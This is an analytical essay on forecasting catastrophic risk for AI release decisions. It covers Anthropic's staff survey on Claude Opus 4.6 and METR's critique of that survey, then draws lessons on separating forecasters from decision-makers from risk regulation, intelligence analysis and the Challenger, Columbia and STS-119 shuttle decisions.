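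The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in online groups and could then revise them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the results as the best estimates available for biological catastrophes, but notes that superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially. The final median forecast of the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts.

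The institute's 2024 report describes a more intensive attempt, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. It brought together 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI. Over eight weeks, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, so the worried group's median was still more than 150 times as high.

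Experimental results may change people's estimates of risk more than argument does. Three months after the first survey about the novice trial, the Forecasting Research Institute told respondents the trial's results and showed them each other's forecasts. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, but the range of estimates became much narrower. It isn't clear how much of this came from the evidence, since some people may have moved towards the group. Showing half the respondents only the results and the other half only the forecasts would have separated the two effects.

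The respondents also predicted that 7 per cent of an AI group would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent if they repeated it in 2030. The earlier group badly misjudged the pace of progress, so a developer should not use these forecasts in place of a new trial.

### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic relied on a survey much more directly when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One of its capability thresholds was the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. A model that could do this might speed up AI development so much that the company could no longer assess the risks in time.

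Automated tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached a concerning level of research ability. It scored 0.612 on a set of research tasks where a score below 0.6 would have been reassuring. On another task, it used experimental software to speed up a piece of code 427-fold. Anthropic equated a 300-fold improvement with 40 hours of expert work. The model still fell short on a few tests, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. Anthropic wrote in the system card published with the model that its conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

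The question was whether better tools and supporting software could make the model a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people first answered that this was unlikely. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had not said "unlikely". Some of their answers looked inconsistent. For example, a respondent might say that the model could replace a researcher but probably could not manage a week-long task, even with human help. Anthropic reported that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

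The system card published the first answers as well as the final count, and called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also mentioned that a check of how staff used the model found many real tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but a new researcher would have found straightforward. Anthropic's periodic assessment of catastrophic risk, the *Risk Report* (2026), gave a shorter account that left out the first answers. It stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

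### What METR found in the survey

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined that claim with access to the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. In May 2026 it published two versions of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. According to METR's summary, the original version found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, because one of the five people contacted again had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true. But the person's only recorded answer was something other than "unlikely", so the accurate result was fifteen noes and one unknown. METR dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

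The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which all 16 people would have ticked whether they thought the chance that the model could replace a researcher was 1 per cent or 45 per cent. Even a unanimous result therefore cannot support a rating of "very low".

METR also criticised the survey's wording. The title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's name for the next level of safeguards, and staff learned from the opening line that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table labelled as covering abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Staff who wanted to be helpful could easily tell which answer the company expected.

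METR considered the follow-up a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, checking only the worrying answers could lower the number of worried people but not raise it. Some of the eleven people who said "unlikely" may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the real one, but nobody went back to ask them.

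The sample size matters less than these faults. If the 16 respondents had been a random sample and had all said no, as many as 17 per cent of the technical staff might still have said yes. The calculation is the same as for a model that fails every attempt. If 1,000 people had been surveyed and all had said no, the figure would be 0.3 per cent. A larger survey would measure staff beliefs better, but would not show whether those beliefs are right.

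Asking whether a model could replace a researcher also missed part of the danger. METR pointed out that progress could accelerate enormously even without full automation, for example if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Its agreement is therefore some reassurance about Opus 4.6, but not about Anthropic's method, because Anthropic made its decision without months of public use to draw on. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review, which limited METR's independence, but it did not do so and removed nothing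 from the text.

### How well people judge what AI does for them

METR had another reason to distrust the survey from its own research. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI tools made programmers faster. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

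The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. Outsiders' predictions were even further off, although Becker and colleagues offered them money for accuracy. Economists predicted a 39 per cent reduction and machine-learning experts predicted 38 per cent.

The slowdown found in METR's first study is out of date. METR (2026) ran a second experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had taken part in the first study finished tasks about 18 per cent faster with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. New recruits were 4 per cent faster, with an interval from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. Both figures are probably too low, because some developers refused to take part rather than work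 without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

The finding that developers misjudged AI's effect on their work has held up better than the slowdown, and METR (2025) considered it the more robust lesson of the first trial. But it doesn't straightforwardly count against Anthropic's survey. The developers overestimated AI, and if Anthropic's staff did too, their doubts about Opus 4.6 would be more reassuring. Judging how much time a tool has saved is also a different task from judging whether it could replace a colleague. The trial shows that people with direct experience of a tool can be badly wrong about it, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff were wrong, or in which direction.

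In a larger survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that answers depended on the wording of the question. The median respondent said AI made them three times faster, but when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable AI made their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. The answers can differ because someone who uses AI to build a polished chart that they would otherwise have skipped appears to save many hours but gains little value.

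METR examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

### Designing a survey that could stop a release

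Anthropic had difficulty choosing whom to ask, because heavy users know a model best but often have the jobs that are easiest to automate, while other staff are more typical but may hardly have tried it. For Opus 4.6, it deliberately included people outside the group of heavy users. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether experience with the model makes people more worried. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the value of the work better than the person doing it. It also notes that Anthropic later polled 130 people about Claude Mythos. That result depends less on a few individuals, but all 130 were still judging their own employer's product.

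An employee who says a model has crossed a threshold may create work for colleagues and delay a launch. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys had much less at stake, but they knew less about unreleased models. A company could draw on its staff's knowledge while reducing the pressure on them by having an outside body collect the answers and withhold the names from management. If some answers need checking, that body should recheck a random selection both from staff who said the model had crossed the threshold and from those who said it hadn't, using the same questions for each group.

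Respondents should give a percentage, or at least have options that go as low as the company's decision threshold. METR suggests adding "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". The drop-in question also asked several things at once: whether someone could build the necessary tools, whether the tools would be ready in three months, and whether the model would then be good enough. Asking about each separately would have shown where the five dissenters differed from their colleagues, and might have made the follow-up unnecessary.

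The published result should include the first answers, the revised answers and the number missing. For Opus 4.6, that would be five people who did not say "unlikely" at first, and either none or one after the follow-up. Non-response also matters, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed for its 2026 survey took part, and they may have been unusually keen on AI or unusually sceptical of it.

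Like a capability test, even a well-designed staff survey provides better evidence that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, since someone who thinks a model can already do a researcher's job may have seen it do so. Two of Anthropic's staff said at first that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher, and the company asked them to clarify what they meant. It could also have given the model a few weeks of an entry-level researcher's work in their teams and checked how much it finished.

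## Separating the people who forecast from the people who decide

Anthropic surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6, followed up with those who gave worrying answers, and then decided to release the model. Many institutions split this work between forecasters, who estimate the probability that something will go wrong, and other people, who set the decision threshold and make the choice.

The main reason for separating the roles is that a forecast can hide a judgement about acceptable risk. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that a model is dangerous but reports 6 per cent, because missing a dangerous model would be much worse than a false alarm. The decision-maker has already allowed for this by withholding any model with a risk above 5 per cent. The company then withholds a model that it should have released under its own rule, because two people have made the same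 allowance. An evaluator who lowers the figure, perhaps to help patients who need the model, can cause the opposite error. Readers of the forecast cannot tell how much of the number comes from the evidence.

### The Red Book and Sherman Kent

In the 1970s, US regulators got into bitter disputes over the health risks of asbestos, saccharin and other substances, and Congress wanted to know whether a separate organisation should estimate such risks. The best-known answer is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book. It distinguishes between risk assessment, which means using evidence to estimate a hazard's health effects, and risk management, which means choosing a response after also considering costs, engineering and politics.

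The Red Book advised agencies to keep this distinction clear but not to move the assessors into a separate organisation. The committee looked at four agencies and found no clear advantage in any administrative structure. It expected separate assessors to respond more slowly to what regulators needed, and it thought the basic problem was a shortage of data, which reorganisation would not fix.

Instead, the committee recommended that agencies write down each assessment, have independent scientists review it, and adopt inference guidelines. An inference guideline is a rule, chosen in advance, for estimating risk from incomplete data. It might specify which curve to use when estimating the effect of a low dose from experiments with high doses. An AI developer's equivalent would be a rule, written before testing, for turning a benchmark score into an estimate of what a novice could do. The EPA,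 the US environmental regulator, says in its own history that it still follows the Red Book's principles.

Sherman Kent, a historian who later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, resigned after the Second World War when the State Department scattered his wartime research unit among the offices that made policy. Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* explains that Kent thought good management could ease most of the problems of working under policymakers, but not the pressure to reach the conclusions they wanted. In a 1949 book he therefore argued that analysts should have their own organisation. He also insisted that analysts keep asking policymakers what they needed to know, and he considered too much distance from policymakers a greater danger than too little.

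Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had also worked in intelligence, objected that Kent's analysts would treat the future as fixed and try only to predict it. Kendall wanted them to identify what the United States could change. His objection also applies to a bare forecast about an AI model. "A 3 per cent chance of serious misuse" is less useful to decision-makers than "3 per cent with the present filters, and 0.5 per cent if only vetted testers get access". Forecasters can give the more useful answer only if the decision-makers have told them the options being considered.

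Davis, who worked at the CIA under Kent, recounts that analysts and policymakers were close in the 1950s but drifted apart over the next two decades. Many analysts assumed that good work would get attention without any guidance, while policymakers increasingly bypassed them. In the 1980s the CIA's managers pushed analysts to work more closely with policymakers again. fp21 also criticises Kent's model, arguing that separation protected objectivity but made analysis less and less relevant to policy. Neither account measures the effect of separation, and it was not the only reason policymakers bypassed the analysts, since President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had a low opinion of the CIA's analysis anyway.

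Kent's working rules have held up better than his views on organisation. *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* (Davis, 2002) reports that he expected analysts to leave out their own policy preferences, state their uncertainty and give reasons when they dissented. He also liked numerical odds. When a colleague complained that these made the office look like a bookmaker's, Kent replied that he would rather be a bookie than a poet. Following the rules did not guarantee accuracy. In 1962 his office failed to foresee that the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

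### Can a forecaster leave values out?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot leave every value judgement to somebody else. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

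Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. If a batch of polio vaccine has a small chance of containing active virus, a vet might reasonably give it to monkeys even though a doctor should not give it to children. A scientist's verdict of safe or unsafe may be wrong for one of them, but if the scientist reports the probability, each can apply their own threshold. Similarly, a 2 per cent probability that an AI model is dangerous might rule out publishing its weights but allow access through the developer's servers.

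Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2 per cent, and so has judged the evidence for that figure to be good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept this hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

Rudner's point matters for a release decision mainly when the range of estimates supported by the evidence includes the threshold. A forecaster who picks a single figure from that range could be deciding whether the model is released, so the forecaster should report the range.

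A more practical objection is that value judgements affect the data before anyone has a probability to report. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how common cancer was. Counting doubtful slides as cancer may lead to needless regulation, while counting them as healthy may leave people exposed. One industry-sponsored re-examination made dioxin look less potent and helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

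People who mark dangerous-capability evaluations can also settle a release decision without realising it. Suppose specialists judge 100 of a model's answers about laboratory work, and find that 10 would clearly succeed, 70 would clearly fail and 20 are doubtful. The success rate is 10 per cent if they count the doubtful answers as failures, and 30 per cent if they count them as successes. If the capability threshold is 20 per cent, that choice could determine whether the model is released.

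Reporting both figures would leave that choice to the decision-maker. But a test involves many such choices, and ten choices with two options each would produce 1,024 versions of the result. So the evaluators have to make most of these choices themselves, but they can tell the decision-maker about the few that could move the result across the threshold.

Douglas also considers whether an outside overseer could make the value judgements for scientists. The overseer would need to follow the work at every stage and have the power to change it, and would still miss errors that only the researchers could imagine. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, for example, physicists on the project calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which few outsiders could have thought of. Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to replace evidence.

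Steele reaches a similar conclusion about government advisers in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, partly because of the format in which they have to report their results. Suppose an adviser's evidence supports any figure from 0.5 to 3 per cent, but the form offers only "below 1 per cent" and "above 1 per cent". The adviser has to consider which mistake would be worse before ticking a box. A form that accepts a range removes that particular problem.

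In 1996 the National Research Council itself put more emphasis on joint discussion. Its report *Understanding Risk* describes value judgements at every step, including how people formulate the problem and which outcomes they consider. It recommends an "analytic-deliberative process", in which specialists, officials and the people affected deliberate together throughout. Outsiders might well point out a harm that an AI company had not thought to test for. But more contact gives people who want a particular result more chances to influence the estimate. A developer could limit this risk by discussing the questions and methods openly but having forecasters make their final estimates in private, as in the IDEA protocol.

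### Forecasters who care about the outcome

Forecasters may also shade their estimates deliberately. In their 1982 paper *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled an expert who knows something that a decision-maker does not and wants a somewhat different decision. The decision-maker cannot check what the expert says. Crawford and Sobel showed that the expert can communicate only in broad categories, because the decision-maker would have good reason to distrust anything more exact. The expert can communicate less as the two people's interests diverge, and if they diverge far enough, the expert's report is worthless.

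In a hypothetical case, a decision-maker will release a model only if the probability of danger is below 1 per cent, but the evaluator would accept anything below 5 per cent. Before the tests, every probability from 0 to 10 per cent is equally likely. The evaluator has a reason to report "below 1 per cent" whenever the true estimate is below 5 per cent. A decision-maker who realises this learns from that report only that the estimate is between 0 and 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent on average, and so withholds the model, even when the true estimate is 0.1 per cent.

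If the evaluator's own limit were 1.5 per cent, the same report would imply an average of 0.75 per cent, and the decision-maker would release the model. An evaluator with a limit of 0.2 per cent would raise too many alarms, but their all-clear would be very convincing. A developer that wants others to believe its all-clears should therefore get them from people who gain nothing from the release.

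The decision-maker can also reduce the problem by checking the evidence. Evaluators are less able to slant a result if someone else can read the model's answers and repeat the test.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

Paying forecasters for accuracy can work for an election, which takes place whatever they predict. But a forecast that a model will cause harm may stop the release, and then nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

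Suppose a forecaster reports a probability *r* that a model will cause serious harm if the company releases it. The company withholds the model if *r* is above 1 per cent. If it releases the model, it later pays the forecaster

1 − (r − x)²

where *x* is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's incentives then depend on what the company pays for a model it withholds. The table gives the expected payment for a forecaster who really believes 3 per cent and for one who believes 0.5 per cent.

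| Payment if withheld | Believes 3%, reports 3% | Believes 3%, reports 0.9% | Believes 0.5%, reports 0.5% | Believes 0.5%, reports 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.970 | 0.995 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.995 | 0.990 |

If the company pays nothing for a withheld model, a forecaster who believes the risk is 3 per cent can expect to earn more by understating it. If the company pays the full amount, a forecaster who believes the risk is 0.5 per cent can expect to earn more by overstating it, because nobody can prove a no-go forecast wrong. A payment of 0.990 removes both incentives, because an honest forecaster who believes the risk is exactly 1 per cent would expect to earn the same amount from a release. But the forecaster would then earn as much for reporting 30 per cent as for reporting 3 per cent, and so would have no financial reason to find out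 which is closer to the truth.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied the related case of a decision-maker who always picks the option with the highest forecast chance of success. They proved that many standard scoring rules fail to reward honesty in this case, but constructed one that rewards it from a single expert. They also found that a trader can always gain by exaggerating in a decision market, where several forecasters trade on the likely results of each option before the decision-maker chooses.

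*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how to restore forecasters' incentive to be honest by adding randomness to the decision. The decision-maker must give every option some chance, however bad its forecast, and pay more for forecasts about options that were unlikely to go ahead. For example, a company could release one in 1,000 of the models with bad forecasts and pay 1,000 times the normal score when it did. The forecaster's expected payment would then be the normal score, however the forecast affected the decision. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) presents a version with the same expected payoffs in which forecasters trade securities.

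No developer could defend such a lottery for publishing weights. It would sometimes release a model that everyone believed was dangerous, and nobody could take it back. The developer would also learn very little from it, because if it withheld five models a year, it would release one at random only about once every 200 years. Making random releases more common would increase the danger in proportion.

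Randomness is much easier to accept in testing. A developer could pick a quarter of its new models at random for a full laboratory trial, whether or not it planned to release them, and pay forecasters for predicting the results. The trials would show which forecasters are good at predicting what a model can do, even if the model was never released, but not which are good at predicting what attackers would do with it.

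### Intelligence forecasts, a flood and an earthquake

Forecasters who do not make the decisions can be accurate. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts, covering March 2005 to December 2011, by 15 analysts in a Canadian government unit that advises on foreign affairs but does not make policy. In 94 per cent of the forecasts, the analysts gave a probability above 50 per cent to an event that happened or below 50 per cent to one that did not. Their probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points, mainly because the analysts were underconfident. They were more underconfident on the questions that mattered most to policymakers. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) again found good calibration and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that analysts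 had expressed in words.

Mandel and Barnes's 2014 study had no comparison group of analysts who also made policy, so it cannot show that separation made the forecasts accurate. They suggest that accountability helped, because the analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. The results also provide little evidence about forecasts of rare catastrophes, since the unit's scale had no value between 0 and 10 per cent. The analysts used numbers only in internal versions of their reports, so policymakers received less precise forecasts than the analysts had made.

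A forecast can lose important information on its way to the people who need it. In 1997 the US National Weather Service predicted for weeks that the Red River would peak at 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The river reached 54 feet, and the flood forced 50,000 people there and across the river to leave their homes, according to MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster* (2007). The prediction included no margin of error, and people took 49 feet as the highest level the river would reach. *Who decides?* (Pielke, 1999) focuses on this misunderstanding. *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, a later review of the flood warnings, also criticises the handling of uncertainty.

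People planning flood defences need to know how likely the river is to rise above a given height, which they can't work out from a single predicted peak. Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 feet, and a town builds its defences 3 feet above the predicted peak. The river would then overtop them about 23 per cent of the time. The forecasters would know more about their past errors and the town more about what a flood would cost, so neither could choose the right height alone. *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction* (Morss and Wahl, 2007) describes a conflict between people's desire for a certain forecast and the risk of missing an event. Forecasters who leave out the margin of error satisfy that desire but hide the risk.

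The roles of forecaster and decision-maker became confused in L'Aquila in 2009. After months of small earthquakes, Italy's Civil Protection Department called its scientific advisers to a meeting in the city on 31 March. The department's head had described the meeting in a phone call as a media operation to reassure the public. At the meeting, a seismologist said a large earthquake was unlikely but nobody could rule it out. The department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that the small tremors were favourable because they released energy, a claim that was not sound seismology, and agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine.

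On 6 April an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives said that some victims had stayed indoors that night because of the official reassurance, although local people traditionally went outside after tremors. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both rulings in 2015. The courts ultimately held the official responsible for his reassurance but did not punish the scientists for their assessment.

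Thomas Jordan, a seismologist who led an international commission on earthquake forecasting after the disaster, argued that the advisers had let themselves be trapped into answering a yes-or-no question. Residents wanted to know whether a large earthquake was coming, but it would have been more useful to tell them how much the probability had risen. If a night outdoors does a family one-thousandth of the harm it could prevent, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a large earthquake is above 0.1 per cent, even if one is still very unlikely. Before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, managers and engineers also confused estimating a risk with accepting it.

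### Which parts of separation to keep

The evidence best supports keeping the two questions separate and writing down the answers. In Grand Forks the forecasters already worked for a separate agency, but people still needed a margin of error. In L'Aquila the scientists could have published a probability in their own words before any official described the risk. Researchers studied both cases because they ended in disaster, so the cases do not show how often a written estimate prevents one. But writing down an estimate takes very little effort, and it lets people check later whether a mistake came from the forecast or from the decision.

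Timing probably matters too, although none of these studies tested it directly. Forecasters should record their estimates before they hear what the decision-makers want, and decision-makers should set the threshold before they see the estimates. Otherwise, a company that sees a risk estimate of 2 per cent can easily persuade itself that a 3 per cent risk was always acceptable.

The case for making forecasters' pay independent of the release decision rests mostly on theory. Forecasters who gain from a release have a reason to bias their reports in favor of it, but the field evidence does not show how much they do so. Moving them to another team would not remove the incentive if they own shares in the company. Outside evaluators have a similar but weaker incentive if they hope the developer will hire them again.

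The evidence for separate reporting lines is the weakest. The Red Book found no clear advantage in them, and the CIA's experience suggests that distance can make forecasters less useful. However, the Red Book studied government agencies, which do not earn money from the products they approve. An AI company does, so it has a stronger reason to protect its forecasters from the people responsible for sales. It could keep them close to the engineers, to learn about the model, but let them send their written estimates directly to the board. Product managers could question an estimate but should not be able to change it or decide the forecasters' pay.

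## Case histories from spaceflight and military operations

Separating forecasters from decision-makers matters most when the planned date is close and senior people want to go ahead. Three decisions made under that pressure are well documented, two about launching the space shuttle and one about the Normandy landings.

### Challenger and the advice not to launch

NASA planned to launch the shuttle Challenger on the morning of 28 January 1986, with seven people aboard, in temperatures of about 26°F (−3°C). Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints between the segments of each booster rocket. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged these rings or leaked past the first of the two in a joint. The worst leak came in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any launch until then. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters,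 feared that the rings would seal too slowly.

The evening before the launch, the engineers explained this to NASA managers in a conference call, and Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, advised against launching below 53°F. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) includes testimony from both sides of the call. When someone asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he replied that he had no data to do so and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness" in the data they had. Another participant objected that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch and that, under this rule, the shuttle might not fly until April.

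Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. A senior vice president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then reversed the advice without polling the engineers. Lund later testified that NASA had always made the company show that it was ready to fly. That evening he and his colleagues had instead tried to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing everyone aboard. The launch director and the two senior officials responsible for the launch had never heard about Thiokol's objection, because Mulloy and his manager considered it settled at their level.

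The managers had also misread the flight record. The Rogers Commission found that they had compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage. Those temperatures ranged from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern, so cold did not seem to matter. The commission's chart of all the flights, including the undamaged ones, shows damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, compared with 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. An AI developer could make the same mistake by studying only the tests in which a model did something alarming.

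Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used data from 23 earlier launches to estimate the probability of a catastrophic joint failure. They put it at 13 per cent or more at 31°F, the temperature at launch, and at 2 per cent or more at 60°F. The first figure is uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees below any temperature in the data, but the case for waiting does not depend on an exact figure. If losing a shuttle and its crew is 1,000 times as bad as a short delay, waiting is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of a loss by more than 0.1 percentage points. Mulloy's point about April was an argument against a permanent 53°F rule, which would have been much more disruptive than postponing one launch. The managers could have postponed that launch and argued about the rule afterwards.

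### Pressure or habit

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The shuttle's 24 successful flights could not support the managers' estimate. By the formula given earlier for repeated failures, applied here to successes, 24 safe flights are consistent with a loss rate of up to about 12 per cent.

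Feynman also criticised the argument that, because gas had eroded the O-rings only a third of the way to the point of failure, they had a "safety factor of three". The designers had not expected any erosion, so its appearance meant they did not understand the joint. He thought NASA's standards had gradually loosened, as it treated each flight that survived damage as a reason to accept damage on the next.

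The commission put more emphasis on poor communication and commercial pressure. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their advice at the urging of NASA's managers, to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that nobody had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. Each time engineers and managers found damage, they had followed the review procedure and agreed that the risk was acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986, a worried engineer had to overturn years of shared conclusions with evidence that his colleagues considered weak.

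There is some evidence for both accounts. Lund testified about pressure from a customer, and Mulloy had waived a formal launch restriction six times in a row without the senior launch officials knowing. On the other hand, in August 1985 Thiokol and NASA managers had briefed NASA headquarters in detail about O-ring damage and advised that it was safe to keep flying.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. If poor communication was the main problem, letting the engineers speak directly to senior officials would probably have stopped the launch. If Vaughan is right, those officials might have accepted the same reasoning as everyone else. The launch director testified that he would not have launched had he known about the 53°F advice, but he said so after the accident. A remedy for normalised deviance would be to write down in advance which results should stop a launch, and to require someone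 outside the programme to approve any exception.

### Columbia and the independent technical authority

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. Harwood (2009) recounts in *NASA officials poised for shuttle launch date debate* that foam had come off on many earlier flights, and that engineers had come to accept it as a risk they understood. In late 2002 managers had decided to keep flying while engineers worked on a fix.

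The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent technical authority, responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers of them. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told the journalist Graham Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". NASA first gave this authority to individual experts, called warrant holders, who did not report to the shuttle programme's managers and were funded from outside it. In 2006 NASA began moving the authority into its ordinary engineering departments, which were also outside the programme's chain of command. Programme managers still controlled spending and schedules but could not relax safety requirements.

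If the programme and the engineers could not agree, either side could appeal, ultimately to NASA's administrator. Michael Griffin, the administrator at the time, argues in *The Role of Governance* that without such a separation, decisions would always favour either the schedule or technical perfectionism. His example is the shuttle flight STS-121 in July 2006. Programme managers decided to launch, engineering and safety officials objected that foam might still come off the tank, and the appeal reached Griffin. He approved the launch, partly because the crew could have waited at the space station for rescue if the shuttle had been damaged. The shuttle returned safely.

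The technical authority therefore gave engineers a way to make sure that the person accepting the risk had heard their objection, but not a final veto. An AI company could similarly let its safety staff appeal a release decision to the chief executive or the board, provided that the product team could not change the capability thresholds or grant itself exceptions.

### STS-119 and the cracked valve

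Under the new arrangements, NASA faced a difficult decision in early 2009 about whether the shuttle Discovery could fly its next mission, STS-119. During a flight the previous November, the shuttle Endeavour's engines had sent more hydrogen than expected towards the fuel tank. An X-ray in December showed damage to one of the three valves that control this flow, and an inspection found that a piece had broken off. The other valves had compensated, and the flight had gone well. But Discovery had valves of the same design. A loose fragment could puncture a hydrogen pipe, and too much pressure in the tank could release hydrogen that might burn.

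This was the only such failure in 124 flights, but the true rate could still have been almost 4 per cent per flight. NASA could not easily replace the valves either. Kohut and Cohen report in *Getting to "Yes"* that only twelve certified valves existed and that nobody had made new ones for years. Technicians had to polish a valve before a microscope could reveal small cracks, and polishing made the valve unfit to fly.

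At the first formal review, on 3 February, engineers reported that they could not say how likely another break was or what a fragment might do. The second, on 20 February, lasted about 13 hours and involved well over 100 people. *STS-119* (Bergin, 2009) reports that the shuttle programme came with a written recommendation to accept the risk and fly. But test results were still arriving, and some safety margins on the charts were marked "to be determined". During the meeting an engineer learned by phone that one set of impact tests had used fragments that were too soft. He told the room that the good results from those tests were no longer conservative.

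Bill Gerstenmaier, who chaired the review, described the problems a delay would cause for the space station and the shuttle schedule. Some people took this as pressure to approve, and others as useful context. He then gave the groups 40 minutes to discuss their views separately before asking each for its decision. *Shuttle launch put on hold* (Harwood, 2009) reports that Gerstenmaier and the shuttle programme's manager both favoured launching but were in the minority, so they postponed the flight. Unlike Thiokol's engineers in 1986, the objectors did not have to prove that the valves would fail.

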